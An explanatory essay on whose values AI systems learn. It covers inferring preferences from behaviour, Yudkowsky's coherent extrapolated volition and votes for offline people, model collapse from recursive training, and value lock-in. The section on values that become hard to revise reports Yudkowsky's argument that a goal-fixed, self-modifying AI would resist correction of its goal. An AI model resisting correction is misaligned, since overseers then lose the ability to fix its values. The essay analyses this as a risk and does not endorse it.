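The observer sees only *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R* from it. If people always chose what was best by their own standards, *p* would be known. But they procrastinate, panic and misjudge risks, so the observer has one equation with two unknowns.

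Take the woman who turned down a job in the capital and stayed with her sick father. All of these explanations fit.

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Caring for her father | She picks what is best by her own values |
| A career | She exaggerates the dangers of moving |
| Nothing at all | She follows custom automatically |
| Her father being left alone | She always picks what is worst by her own values |

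The last two explanations are absurd, but watching her for longer won't rule them out. Even knowing what she would do in every possible situation wouldn't be enough, because any set of values can produce exactly her behaviour when paired with some planner. If an AI picks one of the matching explanations and pursues the values in it, it can't rule out a loss, measured by her real values, at least half as great as the worst possible.

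Scientists usually escape from such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to generate all her choices. "She values doing exactly what she does" adds almost nothing to that, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible account has to add how far she exaggerates each danger and how much she would give up for her father, which makes it longer. Reversing the sensible account, so that she wants the opposite of everything and always chooses badly, costs only two extra minus signs. (The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible accounts are longer rests on informal arguments.)

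People routinely explain each other's behaviour without getting stuck like this, so they must share assumptions about what counts as a sane wish or an understandable mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. An AI needs them too, and can't get them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann still think a few good assumptions and plenty of data might be enough.

An AI's interpretation of behaviour would depend on whose assumptions it used. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A language model has learned how people explain behaviour mostly from those who write online. Given footage of a woman staying at home, it might conclude, as many web authors would, that she was afraid to leave. Her neighbours might see nothing that needed explaining. More footage of villages wouldn't fix this, because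 the gap is in how the model interprets what the footage shows.

Asking the person helps a great deal, as long as the system assumes that people mostly mean what they say. This assumption is also normative, but hardly anyone would reject it.

### A vote for people who have never heard of AI

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for a superintelligence that leaves nobody out. He suggested that it should do what humanity would want if everyone knew more, thought faster, became the kind of person they hope to be and had "grown up farther together". He also proposed that it should act only where people's wishes under these conditions largely agree.

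His example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would want if he knew the facts, is box B. Extrapolation is much harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question is what he would want an AI to do. He would need years of education to give a useful answer, and that education might make him a different person. Even without it, Fred would clearly object to an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

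Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, says the system should consult every living person, and specifically mentions small children and uncontacted tribes. These groups can't vote for or against an AI project, but they will have to live in the future it creates, and the article calls ignoring them because they are powerless "jerkish." Animals and the dead get no vote. The system would still protect animals if most people, on reflection, would want it to, or if a minority wanted it strongly and the rest didn't much care.

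A commenter on the Arbital page objects to equal votes, arguing that if the aim is to keep people from fighting over AI, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to fight. Equal votes would take a lot of influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who can cause trouble. On that reasoning, a herder without a phone would get almost no influence, so the case for including him depends largely on fairness rather than on keeping the peace.

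A weakness of one version of the proposal is that offline people would have an equal say in what the system proposes but no vote on whether to go ahead. After the system had consulted everyone, the project's contributors would vote yes or no on the result. If they rejected it, the system would try again without the parts of anyone's volition that would disregard other people, and the contributors would vote once more.

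### What the system would need to know about them

If everyone has a vote, the remaining problem is finding out what each person values. Yudkowsky imagined using a complete readout of a person's brain, or at least an approximate model of their mind. A brain readout would represent a Hula villager as well as a newspaper columnist, since neither would need to have written anything. No such technology exists, and a community that refuses to share its recordings would be unlikely to welcome it.

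He also thought that a rough statistical picture might be enough for some purposes. The system might be 99% confident, for example, that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with something on reflection. For people's current opinions, that precision is within reach. If the true share is 80%, a random sample needs about

2.58² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,660

interviews, and the size of the population makes almost no difference. A single large survey that reached offline people properly would do it.

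Predicting what people missing from the web would want on reflection would require finding out which of their views depend on beliefs they might learn are false, and which views they would keep. A questionnaire would record that the Yali of Papua are reluctant to sacrifice one person to save several. To extrapolate from that answer, an interviewer would also have to ask what they would do if they had no revenge to fear. It would help even more to follow people over many years and see which beliefs they gave up and why.

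Even with an equal vote, a group could also lose influence because the system has poor evidence of what its members want. Yudkowsky calls uncertainty about what someone would want "spread", and gives agreement less weight where spread is high. He gives no formula, but suppose the system adds up the likely supporters of a change and subtracts the likely opponents. If it is 90% sure that each of a million people with long online histories would favour the change, they contribute 900,000 − 100,000 = 800,000. If it can't tell either way about each of a million offline people, they contribute 500,000 − 500,000 = 0.

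He does build in protection for small groups. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and stopping something should take less agreement than starting it. If the uncertainty is too great, the system should leave the question open. These rules would help a small society that strongly opposed some plan, provided the system could detect the strength of its opposition.

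Growing up "farther together" also has a drawback for a small society. Ten thousand Hula speakers who hypothetically grew up with eight billion other people might end up with views much like everyone else's, and the system could then report agreement where their views had originally differed.

*Time to think about ASI constitutions* criticises the whole proposal for its strong assumptions about how far people's values would converge. Arbital calls the proposal far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at machine intelligence, and recommends starting with a system built for limited tasks. The first general systems would then get their values another way, possibly from the same web text and ratings used to train chatbots.

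### Models that learn from other models' text

The gap could become permanent even without superintelligence if models increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote. Suppose 10% of human writers on some subject hold a minority view. A model learns the right proportion but generates text at a temperature of 0.8, which slightly favours the likelier option. This raises the odds of the minority view to the power 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so the view appears in 6.0% of the model's output. If the next model trains only on that output and generates text the same way, the share falls to 3.1%, and after five generations it is 0.1%.

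If part of each new collection is fresh human writing, and 10% of the writers still hold the view, the view's share stops falling and settles above zero.

| Machine-written share of the text | Where the minority view settles |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| All | Falls towards 0 |

Experiments support the general idea. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of a small language model, each on the previous one's output. Quality fell with each generation, and rare material disappeared first. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in the training data. Liu and colleagues' politically slanted models passed on part of their slant to models trained on their solutions to maths problems, so a later model can inherit opinions from text that contains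 none.

Human and machine text are harder to separate on the real web than in a laboratory mixture. In the writing experiment, GPT-4o supplied about half of the words in essays by Indians who were shown its suggestions, and a crawler would collect those essays as human work. Poorly digitised languages are especially vulnerable to machine text, because bad machine translations already make up much of their web text and people add few new pages. But the share of AI-generated pages has so far grown fastest in English, and developers can filter out much of the worst text or deliberately generate text that expresses rarer views.

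### Values that become hard to revise

The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. Human rulers die, and their heirs often disagree with them, but software can copy itself exactly and doesn't age. A general system could therefore pursue the same goals for as long as its hardware lasted.

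A system could also resist correction. Yudkowsky pointed out that a self-modifying system that always acts to achieve a fixed goal would not let anyone change that goal, because the changed system would achieve less of it. It would then matter much more when the gap was closed. If a project records a thousand Maasai elders next year, a developer can use the recordings in the next model. A system that already resisted correction could learn about the elders' values from the recordings, but it would have no reason to adopt them.

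Arbital illustrates the danger of building in one's own values with the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. A modern developer who wrote in today's liberal values would make the same kind of mistake, even if the values were better. Yudkowsky proposes fixing as little as possible at the start and letting people's extrapolated wishes rewrite the rest. He rejected giving each person their own wish, because the programmers would first have to decide who counts as an individual and how wishes interact, and any mistake would be "enshrined forever".

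Current models are nowhere near this point. Companies replace them every few months and can shift the opinions they express by training them on a few thousand examples. The more immediate danger may be political, because if a handful of people control the most powerful systems, offline people could lose their influence permanently. Better training data wouldn't prevent that, even if it let the systems model those people's values perfectly.

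### Whether being in the data helps a group

A related argument is that once a remote community gets online, its young people may drop old practices before anyone has recorded them. Those practices then die out without reaching the training data, and models trained on what is left make the surviving cultures seem like the only ones.

One of the two main objections people raise online is that a chatbot with Western habits is unlikely to destroy a culture, whereas an AI that could run its own factories and power stations might decide it had no use for humans. Extinction would be the larger harm, and it would end every culture, well recorded or not. That justifies putting more effort into preventing extinction, but it doesn't make the smaller harm acceptable in the many futures where people survive.

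The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that being in the data may not serve a group's values. A model that understands a community's jokes and family quarrels can give its members better advice, but it can also keep their teenagers watching videos until three in the morning. Someone who accepts this can still believe that a well-meaning system needs to understand people to treat them well. One suggestion is to make recordings for the community's own use first, and let its members decide whether to share them for AI training after seeing what happened to other groups that did.

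The Marubo, about 2,000 people in the Brazilian Amazon, have reason to be wary of press coverage. After they got satellite internet in 2023, news stories focused on teenagers constantly on their phones and young men sharing pornography. The tribe sued the New York Times over its article. A model trained on this coverage will learn a lot about the Marubo, but mostly from accounts they disputed in court.
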